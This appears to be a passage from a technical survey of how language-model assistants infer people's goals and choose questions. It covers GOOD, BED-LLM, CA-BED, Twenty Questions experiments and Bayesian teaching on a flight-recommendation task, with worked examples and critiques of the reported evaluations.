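| Unspecified Goal | 0.004 | 73% | 9% |
| wants lemonade | 0.030 | – | 66% |
| wants fruit salad | 0.010 | – | 22% |

If the Unspecified Goal still wins after the new proposals, the assistant does nothing that round and keeps talking.

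This is a sensible use of the probabilities that normalisation hides. A low probability has to be compared with a baseline, and the Unspecified Goal provides one, which is how probable the remark would be from a person about whom the model has no information. If the remark is less probable than this under every listed goal, the list is probably missing something.

GOOD looks for new hypotheses only if the best listed goal explains a remark worse than the Unspecified Goal, which stands for no stated goal. The shopper who wanted ice cream said "and cold, please", a remark with probability 0.005 if the customer wants cocoa. If the model gives the remark probability 0.010 with no stated goal, GOOD will look for new hypotheses, but if the model gives it 0.004, cocoa remains the best explanation and ice cream stays off the list. GOOD can also look for new goals when it doesn't need to. "That sounds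 lovely" is evidence for no goal in particular, so the Unspecified Goal can easily score slightly higher than the listed goals, and GOOD will then propose new ones unnecessarily.

Another weakness is that the same remark is used both to propose new goals and to score them. The language model may propose "wants something refreshing". When told to play someone with that goal, it might give the shopper's words a probability of 0.20, compared with 0.030 under the lemonade goal. The restatement then takes more than 80% of the posterior, although it adds nothing to what the shopper just said. A better prior would not fully solve this, because "something refreshing" includes lemonade and the two goals are therefore not mutually exclusive.

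### What the first version's tests measured

Ma and colleagues tested the scoring by itself on multiple-choice questions with five answers each. GPT-4o-mini rephrased every answer four ways, which made 20 candidate goals, and the original wording of the correct answer served as the person's remark. A result counted as correct if the top-scoring goal was any of the four rephrasings of that answer, so random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, was right 94.4% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter version was right 88.3%. Adding the Unspecified Goal to the list lowered these figures to 93.2% and 86.4%.

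The task is closer to recognising a paraphrase than to inferring a goal. A customer who wants cocoa may say only that it's freezing outside, but the test contained nothing so indirect. The correct goal was also always on the list, so the small drops show that the Unspecified Goal rarely ranks first when the correct goal is listed. They don't show how often it ranks first when the correct goal is missing. Only the top goal counted, so a posterior of 51% on the correct goal scored the same as one of 99.9%. Inflated odds of 400 to 1 would not have affected the score unless they put the wrong goal first.

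The full system then worked with simulated users in a text-based grocery shop and in AI2-THOR, a simulated home. GPT-4o-mini played each user from a written profile, such as someone with a gluten allergy who wants a chocolate cake. The test used ten shopping profiles and five household profiles, with one run for each. It included two simpler systems as baselines: one acted on the conversation without keeping a list of goals, and the other kept a list but asked a language model to name the most and least likely goals instead of computing scores.

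People rated the final carts and the robot's actions, with 13 sets of ratings for shopping and 19 for the household. Their ratings did not differ significantly between GOOD and the baseline without goals in either setting. A language model acting as judge preferred GOOD to that baseline for shopping but not for the household. In both settings, GOOD clearly beat the baseline that kept a list without scores, whether people or the language model judged.

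Using the role-play scores to choose from the list worked better than a direct request, but the list and scores together gave no detectable gain over reading the conversation alone. Keeping a list may have made the results worse, and the scores may only have made up for that. With one run per profile and small panels, a modest benefit could also have gone unnoticed.

### Contests in place of a likelihood

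In the second version, a language model reads the conversation and two candidate sets of goals, and decides which set better represents what the person wants, without estimating how probable the person's words are. If the model picks one set, that set gets 2 points won and the other gets 2 points lost. If it judges both equally likely, each gets 1 point won, and if it judges both equally unlikely, each gets 1 point lost. GOOD compares a random 30% of the possible pairs.

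This approach works with closed models and with models that reason before answering, and it avoids accumulated token errors. Each verdict also uses the whole conversation, so an allergy mentioned in round two still counts in round five.

GOOD summarises a set's record with a Beta distribution, as Austin and colleagues' PEBOL does for films and recipes. Here the two totals are the points won, α, and the points lost, β, and the distribution describes the set's "true" win rate. The mean is again α / (α + β), and the variance is

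αβ / ((α + β)² (α + β + 1))

A set with 8 points won and 2 lost has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.0145. (The pseudocode first adds 1 to each total, which lowers the mean to 0.75 and barely changes the variance.) If GOOD repeats the same contests on the same conversation and gets the same verdicts, the record becomes 16 to 4. The mean is still 0.80, but the variance falls to 0.0076, although the shopper has said nothing new.

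The variance measures how precisely GOOD has estimated the language model's average verdict, not how much the conversation reveals about the person. PEBOL's uncertainty fell after irrelevant answers, and GOOD's can fall without any answer. A longer list of sets also lowers the variance, because each set takes part in more contests per round, an average of 2.7 with 10 sets and 5.7 with 20.

A set of goals counts as certain enough to act on when its mean is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02. The variance condition never has any effect at these settings, because under the pseudocode a mean of 0.85 requires α + β to be at least 7, which keeps the variance at or below about 0.015. A set of goals passes both tests if it has won five points and lost none, which can take as few as three contests.

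### Why a win rate is not a probability

Ma and colleagues describe the contests as an attempt to compute a distribution over sets of goals, but the means do not form one. Suppose the shopper wants either a chocolate cake or a vanilla cake, the two are about equally likely, and the list also contains eight absurd alternatives. If GOOD runs all 45 contests, each cake earns 16 points for beating the eight alternatives and 1 more for tying with the other cake. With the pseudocode's added points, both cakes have a mean of 18/19, or 95%. The shopper wants only one cake, so neither can have a probability much above 50%, yet both pass the test for action.

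The result also depends on which other sets are on the list. Without the eight absurd alternatives, the two cakes would be compared only with each other, tie, and have means of 67%. Adding the alternatives raised both means to 95%. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, adding a hypothesis that doesn't fit barely changes the probabilities of the others.

Clear verdicts also lose information about how strong the evidence is. A win earns 2 points whether the sets are 51% and 49% likely or 99% and 1%. If the verdicts were random, so that a set that was 51% likely won only 51% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model that Handa and colleagues used could recover the underlying strengths from many contests. But GOOD runs its language model with as little randomness as possible, so repeated contests mostly give the same answer and reveal little more than how the sets rank.

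Each verdict also mixes two questions. The prompt asks which goals better represent what the person wants, but adds that the likelier list should not contain anything dangerous to them. A goal could therefore have a low mean because the person probably doesn't want it or because they shouldn't have it. An assistant should distinguish these cases, because someone who wants something dangerous may need a warning rather than a different purchase.

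Ma and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying several settings on one shopping profile and comparing the results with the cost per round. They suggest that users could adjust the thresholds to suit their tolerance for risk. This would work only if the means were calibrated, which one could check by counting how many of the sets that reached 85% agree with the simulated user's profile. The evaluations of both versions of GOOD measure how often the top goal is right and how useful the resulting cart, actions or code are, but they don't include this test.

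### When the true goal is not on the list

The 2026 revision of *Open-Universe Assistance Games* separately tests inference on 30 questions. When the true answer was on the list, the contests found it every time, while the alternatives found it 56% to 63% of the time. This advantage is large even for such a small test, since a method with 90% accuracy would get all 30 right only about once in 24 attempts. When the true answer might be missing, every method scored about 33%.

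The equal scores suggest that the list itself was limiting the scores and that better ranking could not help. This is the ice-cream problem again, and the contests can make it worse because some set usually wins.

The second version replaces the Unspecified Goal with a "Baseline" goal, which stands for anything not on the list. GOOD never removes it, and the assistant falls back on it when no other goal is likely. The first version estimated how probable the remark would be from a person with no stated goal. In the second, the judging model is told to choose the Baseline if the other option is unlikely, but with no threshold for "unlikely", so it has to decide when a partial fit is too poor. The second version also proposes more goals in every round instead of waiting for an alarm.

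More proposals help only if the language model can generate the right goal. Ma and colleagues argue that assistants working directly from a conversation struggle with uncommon or personal requirements because their training data rarely contain them. The models that write GOOD's goals were trained on similar data, so they may well omit the same requirements. A person can at least read an explicit list and object to it, and the researchers suggest letting people correct the list as future work.

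### Shopping, housework and code

In the 2025 experiments, GOOD's second version did better than a baseline that chose its actions from the full conversation. The table compares scores from human raters and a language model judge on the same three sets of runs with GPT-4.1-mini. "Direct ranking" is a variant of GOOD that keeps a list but asks a language model to pick the most likely set instead of running contests.

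| Method | Shopping, people | Shopping, model judge | Household, people | Household, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, no goals | 65% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| GOOD with contests | 75% | 82% | 63% | 76% |
| GOOD with direct ranking | 77% | 84% | 62% | 48% |

Unlike the first version, this one had a clear advantage with human raters, of about 10 points for shopping and 20 for the household. In the household, the baseline often kept talking or repeated useless actions until it got stuck. The contests made little difference to human ratings, which were almost equal for the two variants of GOOD in both settings. The model judge's ratings showed a large gap between the variants, but only in the household. These results mainly support keeping an explicit list of goals and provide little evidence about how to score it.

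Ma and colleagues report that human and model ratings correlated at 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the household. Both figures can be reproduced from the three averages in each pair of columns, so each correlation is based on three points. Human and model ratings of individual carts could still differ widely.

With o4-mini, a model that reasons before answering, the contests scored 83% for shopping and 69% for the household according to the model judge. Direct ranking scored 78% and 67%, and the baseline scored 78% and 45%. Direct ranking took 43 minutes per shopping trip, compared with 10 for the contests and under 4 for the baseline.

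The 2026 revision uses newer models, adds a baseline that works from a summary of the conversation, and extends the tests to programming. One set of ten simulated users wants short Python functions. Five want the same function, and four of those five add a preference, such as a comment on every line or as few lines as possible. These preferences make a good test of goal inference because code that doesn't meet them still runs. A second set of five users wants repairs to existing software and describes the faults in deliberately vague terms. One says only that labels sometimes point to the wrong identifiers.

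Across the shopping, household and programming tasks, GOOD usually held longer conversations than the baseline that had the full transcript, which made it slower and more expensive. The contests took longer than direct ranking in the household and software-repair tasks, and less time in the other two. Longer conversations make it harder to compare quality, since an assistant that asks more questions learns more whether or not it keeps a list. Letting every system ask the same number of questions would separate the effect of keeping a list from the effect of asking more questions.

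The revised scoring of shopping carts can also give a high score to an assistant that misses an important goal. Essential ingredients make up 40% of the score, optional ones 30% and the absence of forbidden items 30%. One simulated user, Zoe, wants to bake a lemon cake and is allergic to nuts. A cart with all her ingredients plus a bag of almonds would score 8 out of 10, and an empty cart would score 3. An assistant could therefore lose only two points for overlooking her allergy, even though this is the one mistake that could put her in hospital.

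Two more scores measure how well the conversation justifies each change to the goals and how clearly the assistant's actions follow from those goals. The judge, again a language model, is instructed to treat the absence of visible goals as a failure in itself. Neither baseline displays any goals, so both are at a disadvantage on these scores, however well they act.

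## Choosing the next question with a language model's own probabilities

In GOOD, a language model writes each question without calculating how much the answer would narrow down the goal. OPEN, the news recommender of Handa and colleagues, calculates this as expected information gain, using a fixed formula for how people choose between topics. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) computes it from a language model's own probabilities, so the hypotheses can be anything the model can describe, and the questions can be about anything with a short list of possible answers. BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, which treats each question as an experiment.

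### What a question is worth

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely goals have 2 bits, and a certainty has 0. For a question x, an unknown goal θ and an answer y, the expected information gain has two equivalent forms:

EIG(x) = H[P(θ)] − average over y of H[P(θ | y, x)]

EIG(x) = H[P(y | x)] − average over θ of H[P(y | θ, x)]

The first form measures how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the goal. The second, which Mindermann and colleagues used for Alice's flights, starts from the uncertainty about the answer.

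Suppose a shop assistant thinks a customer is equally likely to want cocoa, lemonade, noodles or fruit salad, and can ask one of two questions.

| | "Is it a drink?" | "Have you had a long day?" |
|---|---|---|
| P(yes) if cocoa | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| P(yes) if lemonade | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| P(yes) if noodles | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| P(yes) if fruit salad | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Uncertainty about the answer | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
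| Average uncertainty once the goal is known | 0.29 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.71 bits | 0.03 bits |

The first form gives the same results. After a "yes" to the drink question, cocoa and lemonade have 47.5% each and the other two have 2.5% each, which leaves 1.29 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty. After a "yes" to the other question, the probabilities are 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, which leaves 1.97 bits. The answers to both questions are equally hard to predict, but only the drink question reduces the uncertainty much.

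Expected information gain counts every bit equally, however much depends on it. If 5% of customers have a nut allergy and all customers answer truthfully, asking about it is worth 0.29 bits. An assistant that maximises information would ask about drinks first, although a mistake about the allergy would be far worse. CLIPS, by contrast, accounts for the costs of actions but assigns no value to gaining information. The general theory allows other measures of a question's usefulness, but Choudhury and colleagues use expected information gain and stop after a fixed number of questions.

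### Treating answers as certain

Earlier systems left out the second entropy term. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) gave GPT-4 a list of ten products of one type, such as phone cases. A simulated shopper wanted one of them. GPT-4 proposed eight yes-or-no questions at a time. For each product, it scored each possible answer 1 if the answer was consistent with the product's description and 0 if not. The program started with equal probabilities for all ten products, used the scores as likelihoods, and asked the question that would leave the least expected uncertainty about which one the shopper wanted.

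In 150 shopping tasks, this method did better after three questions than two prompting methods did after four. In one of those two, GPT-4 reasoned before each question. Little was left to learn by the fourth question, because three yes-or-no answers can separate eight products.

Treating answers as certain is reasonable when a product description settles the question, but not for "Have you had a long day?" If GPT-4 judged that cocoa and noodle customers would say yes and the others no, the question would appear to provide a full bit of information, as much as the drink question. A "no" would then permanently rule out cocoa, although 40% of cocoa customers give that answer. The test was unlikely to reveal such mistakes because GPT-4 also played the shopper and presumably read the descriptions in much the same way.

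### Two orders, two joint distributions

Using a language model's graded probabilities avoids this problem but raises another. Bayes' rule assumes a single joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of goal and answer. This distribution can be built by generating a goal and then the answer of someone with that goal, or by generating an answer and then a goal that fits it. Both orders would give the same distribution if the model's probabilities were consistent, but a language model gives different distributions depending on the order.

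Suppose a shopper wants either cocoa or lemonade, and the question is "Do you want something cold?" The model first gives lemonade a probability of 0.10, then gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 if the goal is lemonade and 0.05 if it is cocoa. The joint probability of lemonade and "yes" is therefore about 0.10. Suppose the same model instead predicts the answer first and gives "yes" a probability of 0.50. It then gives lemonade a probability of 0.80 after a "yes" and 0.10 after a "no", so the joint probability of lemonade and "yes" is 0.40. The question's expected information gain is 0.30 bits when the model predicts the goal first and 0.40 bits when it predicts the answer first.

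The second order also implies that lemonade had a 45% chance before the question, although the model's direct estimate was 10%. Another question could imply a third figure, but an assistant's current belief about the goal should not depend on which question it is considering.

BED-LLM generates a possible goal first, then predicts the answer to a question given that goal. The first step only has to supply samples, and language models are good at producing plausible samples, even of long texts. The second step has to supply the probability of every possible answer, including unlikely ones, because the program calculates the entropy from them. For a yes-or-no question, these probabilities are two numbers from the output layer. In the reverse order, the program would have to calculate the entropy of goals. A goal might be a whole paragraph about someone's taste in films, which the model could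 word in countless ways, so the entropy would partly measure variety of wording.

Choudhury and colleagues do not recommend this order for every problem. If an assistant only needs to find out whether someone has an allergy, a free-text answer would be more complicated than the fact being inferred, so the answer should come first. The definition of the goal matters for a similar reason. When someone wants a computer program, they suggest that the unknown could be the program's output instead of its code, since different code can do the same thing.

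### From samples to beliefs

BED-LLM rebuilds its list of possible goals before every question instead of updating the probabilities of a fixed list. The language model reads the conversation and writes varied hypotheses about the goal. For each one, the program computes the probability of every answer the person has given so far and rejects the hypothesis if any of these probabilities is below 0.2. Hypotheses from the previous turn stay on the list if they also fit the latest answer. If too few remain, the model writes more, for up to three rounds. The program then removes duplicates and gives each remaining hypothesis the same probability. Filbry and colleagues based their version of Twenty Questions on this procedure.

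The filter uses the likelihood only to decide which animals stay on the list. Suppose two animals remain after four answers, each of which had a probability of 0.95 under the first animal and 0.25 under the second. With equal priors, Bayes' rule would make the first animal about 200 times as probable as the second, but BED-LLM gives each 50%. The prior doesn't affect the weights either, so a dog and an aye-aye count equally once both are listed, though the model may be more likely to list the dog.

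This creates a gap between the gain BED-LLM predicts and the gain it obtains, because the prediction assumes a Bayesian update. In the shop, a "yes" to the drink question would eliminate noodles and fruit salad, since 0.05 is below the threshold. Uncertainty would fall by 1 bit instead of 0.71. The extra 0.29 bits are unjustified, because one noodle customer in twenty would say "yes" and BED-LLM would then remove their actual goal from the list. The question about the long day would eliminate nothing.

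A simpler method is to put the conversation in the prompt and treat the model's probabilities for the goal as the posterior, but Choudhury and colleagues found that this posterior became overconfident too early. In one game, they drew 200 separate guesses about a famous person after two questions, and most were one of a few names, such as Vincent van Gogh. The model's hypotheses also contradicted earlier answers. After "yes" to "Is the person male?" and "yes" to a question about civil rights, GPT-4o-mini listed 15 people, including Angela Davis and Rosa Parks.

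Both problems worsened as conversations grew longer. The paper suggests that this kind of task is unusually hard for a language model, partly because each good question yields a different kind of information, which the model must combine with the rest. The model also cannot get a particular user's tastes from its training, so it has to rely on the user's answers.

### Twenty Questions

To choose a question, BED-LLM has the language model write up to 15 candidates and computes the expected information gain of each across the current list of hypotheses. The list can be short. In one game, the ranking of five candidate questions was the same with ten hypotheses as with 85.

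The targets in the main test were 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 assorted things. The asking model knew the category but not the list of targets. A separate model knew the target and answered each question without seeing the rest of the conversation. The researchers recorded the asking model's best guess after each turn without counting it as a question. The table gives the percentage of targets that GPT-4o had identified by the end of the game, with another copy of GPT-4o answering its questions.

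| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Prompting with written reasoning | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Most even split, treating answers as certain | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| BED-LLM without the second entropy term | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| BED-LLM generating the answer before the goal | 70 | 55 | 26 |
| BED-LLM with raw in-context beliefs | 25 | 52 | 19 |
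| BED-LLM's candidate questions, with GPT-4o choosing | 70 | 50 | 42 |

With 100 targets per category, each figure has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the gap between 93 and 88 could be due to chance. But BED-LLM came first in every category with all six models tested. Its lead over direct prompting ranged from 16 to 72 points.

On animals, removing the filter made the method do worse than direct prompting. A question that divides a list well is little use if the list contradicts the information already gathered. The researchers also took the final guess from the model's current beliefs, so these results do not show how much of the filter's benefit came from better questions and how much from better guesses.

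The second entropy term raised accuracy on celebrities by 22 points and needed no extra calls to the model, because both terms use the same answer probabilities. The answer-first version was less accurate and much slower. With Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, it took about 41 hours to play all the animal games, compared with two and a half hours for BED-LLM and 26 minutes for direct prompting.

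Unlike GOOD's first version, BED-LLM computes the probability of an answer from the goal and the question, without the earlier conversation. Adding the conversation lowered its success rate in 13 of 15 comparisons, although many differences were small. Double-counting evidence is less of a risk in this game because questions whose answers the assistant can already predict have almost no expected information gain, so it rarely asks them.

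When a second copy of the asking model gives the answers, BED-LLM's assumed likelihood is close to the true one. An assistant doesn't have this advantage with a real person, so Choudhury and colleagues also paired different models as asker and answerer, and BED-LLM kept its lead. This is a useful check, but two language models probably agree with each other about facts about animals more reliably than they agree with any one person about matters of taste.

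### Films and less certain answers

For a second test, OpenAI's o3 used the film ratings of 200 real people to write a one-paragraph profile of each person's tastes. Using these profiles, a language model then played each person. The asking model could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with four specific answers and "none of the above". After each answer, it recommended ten films, and the model playing the person rated each film from 1 to 5 based on the profile.

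BED-LLM's film recommendations received higher ratings than those from direct prompting, but direct prompting was a stronger baseline than in Twenty Questions. The advantage was clearest when the asking and answering models came from different families. Without the second entropy term, BED-LLM did no better than direct prompting. The paper illustrates why with a question about ice cream, which looks informative because people's answers vary widely but gives no evidence about their taste in films.

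The asking model wrote its recommendations from the conversation, not from its list of hypotheses, so this test mainly measures the quality of the questions and is weaker evidence about the beliefs used to choose them. BED-LLM aimed for a minimum of only five hypotheses, each a paragraph describing a possible viewer. Probably none is exactly right, and several may be partly right, so their equal probabilities are hard to interpret.

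The filter is also stricter with five possible answers. The paper gives a single threshold, 0.2, for all its experiments, and a profile that makes all five answers equally likely gives each a probability of 0.2. If the person picks an answer whose probability under a profile is only slightly below 0.2, the filter removes the profile, although the answer is barely evidence against it.

### Letting no single answer decide

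Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *CA-BED*, replace the filter with a Bayesian update on a fixed list of hypotheses. A language model writes out the probability of each answer under each hypothesis as a number. The researchers prefer this to output-layer probabilities, which they say many conversational models either do not reveal or push close to 0 and 1. The program then adjusts each stated probability p:

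p′ = 0.7 · p + 0.3

An answer that the model considers impossible therefore still counts as 0.3, compared with 1 for an answer it considers certain, so no single answer can change the odds between two hypotheses by more than a factor of 10/3. The adjusted values for "yes" and "no" add up to 1.3, but this sum is the same for every hypothesis and cancels in Bayes' rule. CA-BED also plans two questions ahead and stops when one hypothesis reaches 80%.

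Arnould and colleagues compared it with Uncertainty of Thoughts, an earlier method that eliminates every hypothesis inconsistent with an answer. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 on a version of Twenty Questions with 111 known possibilities and on murder mysteries with five suspects each.

| Method | Twenty Questions | Average questions | Murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 60.4% | 7.2 | 29.0% |
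| The same, with adjusted probabilities and the 80% stopping rule | 90.1% | 12.8 | 33.0% |
| CA-BED | 82.9% | 12.8 | 46.0% |

Direct prompting scored 57.7% and 27.6%. In Twenty Questions, nearly all the benefit came from not letting a single answer eliminate a hypothesis, since the older method matched CA-BED once it had this change. CA-BED's graded likelihoods may have helped more in the murder mysteries, where a suspect's answer is rarely conclusive, though the confidence intervals overlap. BED-LLM's filter can also eliminate a hypothesis after one answer, but these experiments did not include BED-LLM.

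This caution makes games longer. If every answer halves the list, seven questions are enough to separate 111 possibilities. Under CA-BED's adjustment, raising the probability of one possibility from 1 in 111 to 80% takes about eleven questions, even when they are well chosen and the answers are perfectly clear. The observed averages of 7.2 and 12.8 questions are close to these figures.

The adjustment is also the same for every question. It helps when the model is wrong or the answer is ambiguous, but it discards good evidence when the answer is clear, such as when someone says they are allergic to nuts. Multiple-choice questions, which allow more than two answers, raised CA-BED's score in Twenty Questions to 89.2% and shortened the games to 8.8 questions, but they lowered its score in the murder mysteries to 38.0%, apparently because the model wrote options that overlapped.

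### Asking well and keeping track

Arnould and colleagues also gave the finished conversations to a separate reasoning model and asked it to name the answer. With conversations from direct prompting, it was correct in 94.6% of Twenty Questions games and 94.9% of murder mysteries, compared with 85.6% and 43.0% with conversations from CA-BED. Direct prompting had therefore usually drawn out enough information to identify the answer, but the model asking the questions had failed to use it.

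The researchers suggest that direct prompting produces more outright guesses, and that once the other player confirms one, the answer is obvious to a later reader. That may be part of the explanation, but a player whose correct guess is confirmed should also have won the game.

*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) found a similar pattern without any Bayesian program. Models had up to 30 yes-or-no questions to identify one of the world's 40 largest cities. Qwen3-30B without written reasoning won 10% of games when it saw only the conversation, and every game when the prompt also listed the cities still in play. Without that list, written reasoning raised the smaller Qwen3-8B's win rate from 8% to 94%. Keeping track of the remaining cities was evidently a large part of the difficulty, and some models can do it in their own reasoning. Filbry and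 colleagues therefore suggest that programs such as BED-LLM may become unnecessary for reasoning models.

Two later groups had less success with BED-LLM on small models. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) reimplemented it with two sizes of Qwen2.5. With the 14-billion-parameter model, it did worse than direct prompting on animals. Across all their settings, it took 25 to 36 times as long as direct prompting. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) tested it with a small 2026 model, Gemma-4-E4B. BED-LLM did only modestly better than the same model with written reasoning, and in some categories it did worse than the model without reasoning. Written reasoning by itself lowered this model's success rate in every category, so the gains Pedrozo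 and colleagues found do not extend to all small models.

Small model size alone does not explain the discrepancy, because Choudhury and colleagues had raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on animals from 8% to 63%. The implementations and scoring differed. Hartmann and colleagues' version forced a guess when fewer than three candidates remained, whereas the original waited until only one remained. The original scoring also gave credit for a correct best guess after the last question, while Hartmann and colleagues required the model to name the target within its 20 questions.

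Kriz and colleagues suspect that the small model's own hypotheses and answer probabilities were too poor for the calculation to work. This is plausible because BED-LLM takes both from the same model, and an animal that the model never lists cannot affect the choice of question. In their own method, GPT-5 supplies the answer probabilities for a fixed list of hypotheses, and the small model learns from the resulting information gains. After training, the small model asks questions without BED-LLM's calculations, and a game takes 39 seconds on average instead of 40 minutes.

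## Training a language model to imitate a Bayesian assistant

Kriz and colleagues showed that a small model can learn to produce good questions by copying the results of a calculation that takes a lot of compute. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to updating beliefs in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote an exact Bayesian assistant for a small recommendation task, recorded its conversations with simulated users, and trained language models to make the same recommendations. A model trained this way has no list of goals or formula for how people choose, so any assumptions it makes about their choices come from its training.

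### The flight task

The task is a simplified version of Lin and colleagues' flight-booking game, without the spoken remarks. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights, and recommends one. The simulated user then names the flight they wanted. These choices are the assistant's only evidence about the user's preferences. After every round, the researchers also measured the assistant's accuracy on 100 new sets of three flights, where random guessing would be right a third of the time. The assistant received no feedback on these sets.

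Each user has four weights, one per feature, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights, and 1 means a strong preference for expensive ones. There are 625 possible combinations of weights, which leaves 624 users after excluding the one who is indifferent to everything. Every feature runs from 0 to 1, and the user always picks the flight with the highest weighted sum of its features.

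The exact assistant starts with equal probabilities for all 624 users. Its likelihood is 1 if the chosen flight is best under a given list of weights and 0 otherwise, which is the Boltzmann-rational model with β set to infinity. The assistant then averages the weights over the posterior and recommends the flight that scores highest under the average.

A version with two features and weights of −1, 0 or 1 has only eight possible users, so it can be worked by hand. In the first round, flight A is cheap and slow (price 0.2, duration 0.7), B is expensive and fast (price 0.9, duration 0.1), and C is in between (price 0.5, duration 0.6). The user picks A. In the second round, the flights are D (price 0.3, duration 0.9), E (price 0.4, duration 0.2) and F (price 0.8, duration 0.5).

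| Weight on price | Weight on duration | Best flight, round 1 | Probability after the user picks A | Best flight, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | A | 1/4 | E |
| −1 | 0 | A | 1/4 | D |
| −1 | 1 | A | 1/4 | D |
| 0 | 1 | A | 1/4 | D |
| 0 | −1 | B | 0 | E |
| 1 | −1 | B | 0 | F |
| 1 | 0 | B | 0 | F |
| 1 | 1 | C | 0 | F |

Four users remain, and their average weights are −0.75 on price and 0.25 on duration. Flight D scores 0 under these weights, E scores −0.25 and F about −0.48, so the assistant recommends D. If the user wanted E, the recommendation was wrong, but D was still the best guess because it suits three of the four remaining users. The user's choice of E then leaves only the first user in the table.

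In the full task, the exact assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. It didn't reach 100% because several lists of weights usually still fit all five choices.

### What untrained models did

Qiu and colleagues first tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025 without any special training. Five of them gained at most three percentage points between the first round and the last, finishing between 37% and 42%: Gemma 2 in two sizes, the smaller versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and GPT-4.1 Mini. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and the larger Qwen 2.5 from 42% to 49%. The best model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, took five rounds to reach 58%, which the exact assistant reached after one. People who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users went from 39% to 47%.

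The researchers tried several simple fixes on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Asking it to reason step by step, giving it the flights as plain numbers, and letting it play 30 rounds all made almost no difference. Even when they gave it the exact Bayesian assistant's probabilities for each of the user's preferences, its recommendations were right only 38% of the time. The model was therefore failing both to work out the preferences and to use them to choose a flight.

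van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of the work by two of its researchers, say that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That rule does badly here because as many simulated users prefer expensive flights as cheap ones.

These results are not a good guide to current models. Qiu and colleagues did not test any models trained to reason at length before answering. *BayesBench* (2026) also found that larger models accumulate evidence better, though they still do not reliably match the Bayesian answer.

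### Why a teacher that guesses can beat one that knows

Qiu and colleagues then trained the smallest Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on 6,240 recorded conversations, ten for each simulated user. They compared two teaching methods. In oracle teaching, the recorded assistant knows the user's weights and always recommends the flight the user wants. In Bayesian teaching, the recorded assistant is the exact Bayesian assistant, which is often wrong in the early rounds.

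Bayesian teaching produced more accurate models than oracle teaching. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B reached 76% accuracy with Bayesian teaching and 61% with oracle teaching. Llama reached 75% and 62%, and Qwen 68% and 53%. The Bayes-trained models also made the same recommendation as the exact Bayesian assistant about 80% of the time. The test flights were new, but the test users had the same 624 lists of weights as the training users, so these scores do not show how the models would perform for users with other weights.

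The small example suggests why the oracle is a poor teacher. After the user picks A, four users are still possible, and the student can't tell them apart. The oracle recommends D for three of them and E for the fourth, so the student is trained on conflicting answers to the same question. The Bayesian teacher recommends D for all four.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that a student who copies a better-informed teacher learns the average of the teacher's actions over everything the student cannot see. The result can be disastrous, as in one of their examples with four doors. A safe door gives a reward of 1, but the agent must find its code by trial and error. Of the other three doors, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it immediately. The student does not know,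 so it learns to open one of the three at random, for an average reward of −2/3.

Averaging does much less harm in the flight task. A student that has learned "D with probability 75%, E with probability 25%" will still recommend D if it picks the more likely flight, and these probabilities are the correct Bayesian predictions of the user's choice. *Everything Is Prediction* makes the general point that a model trained to predict the next word is learning to estimate Bayesian predictions, because predicting well requires inferring the hidden cause of the text so far. With unlimited data and perfect training, an oracle-trained model should therefore do at least as well as a Bayes-trained one on this task.

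The Bayesian teacher probably does better because a student can learn more from it in a few thousand conversations. The oracle's answers depend partly on information the student cannot see, so the student needs many examples before the conflicting answers average out. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes a similar result for teachers that supply probabilities. Such teachers help by giving the student less variable targets, and the best one is the teacher whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which may not be the most accurate teacher. Qiu and colleagues' students saw only a recommended flight, not probabilities, but the Bayesian teacher's recommendation depended only on the conversation so far.

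Two further experiments with Gemma tested other explanations for the Bayesian teacher's success. The first tested whether any wrong answers in training would help, by preventing the model from memorising its examples. The researchers replaced 40% of the oracle's recommendations with random wrong flights, roughly matching the Bayesian teacher's error rate, and the student reached only 45%. The second tested whether the Bayesian teacher succeeded because its prior matched the simulated users. The student still reached 71% when the teacher's prior was taken from Gemma's own expectations, and 66% when that prior was reversed.

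These experiments do not rule out the lack of corrections in the ordinary oracle's conversations as an explanation. The oracle never makes a mistake, so its students never see a user correct the assistant, yet when tested they make mistakes and receive corrections all the time. The version with random errors did include corrections, but it also trained the student to make random errors, so its poor result could come from either the corrections or the errors.

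### From flights to hotels and shopping

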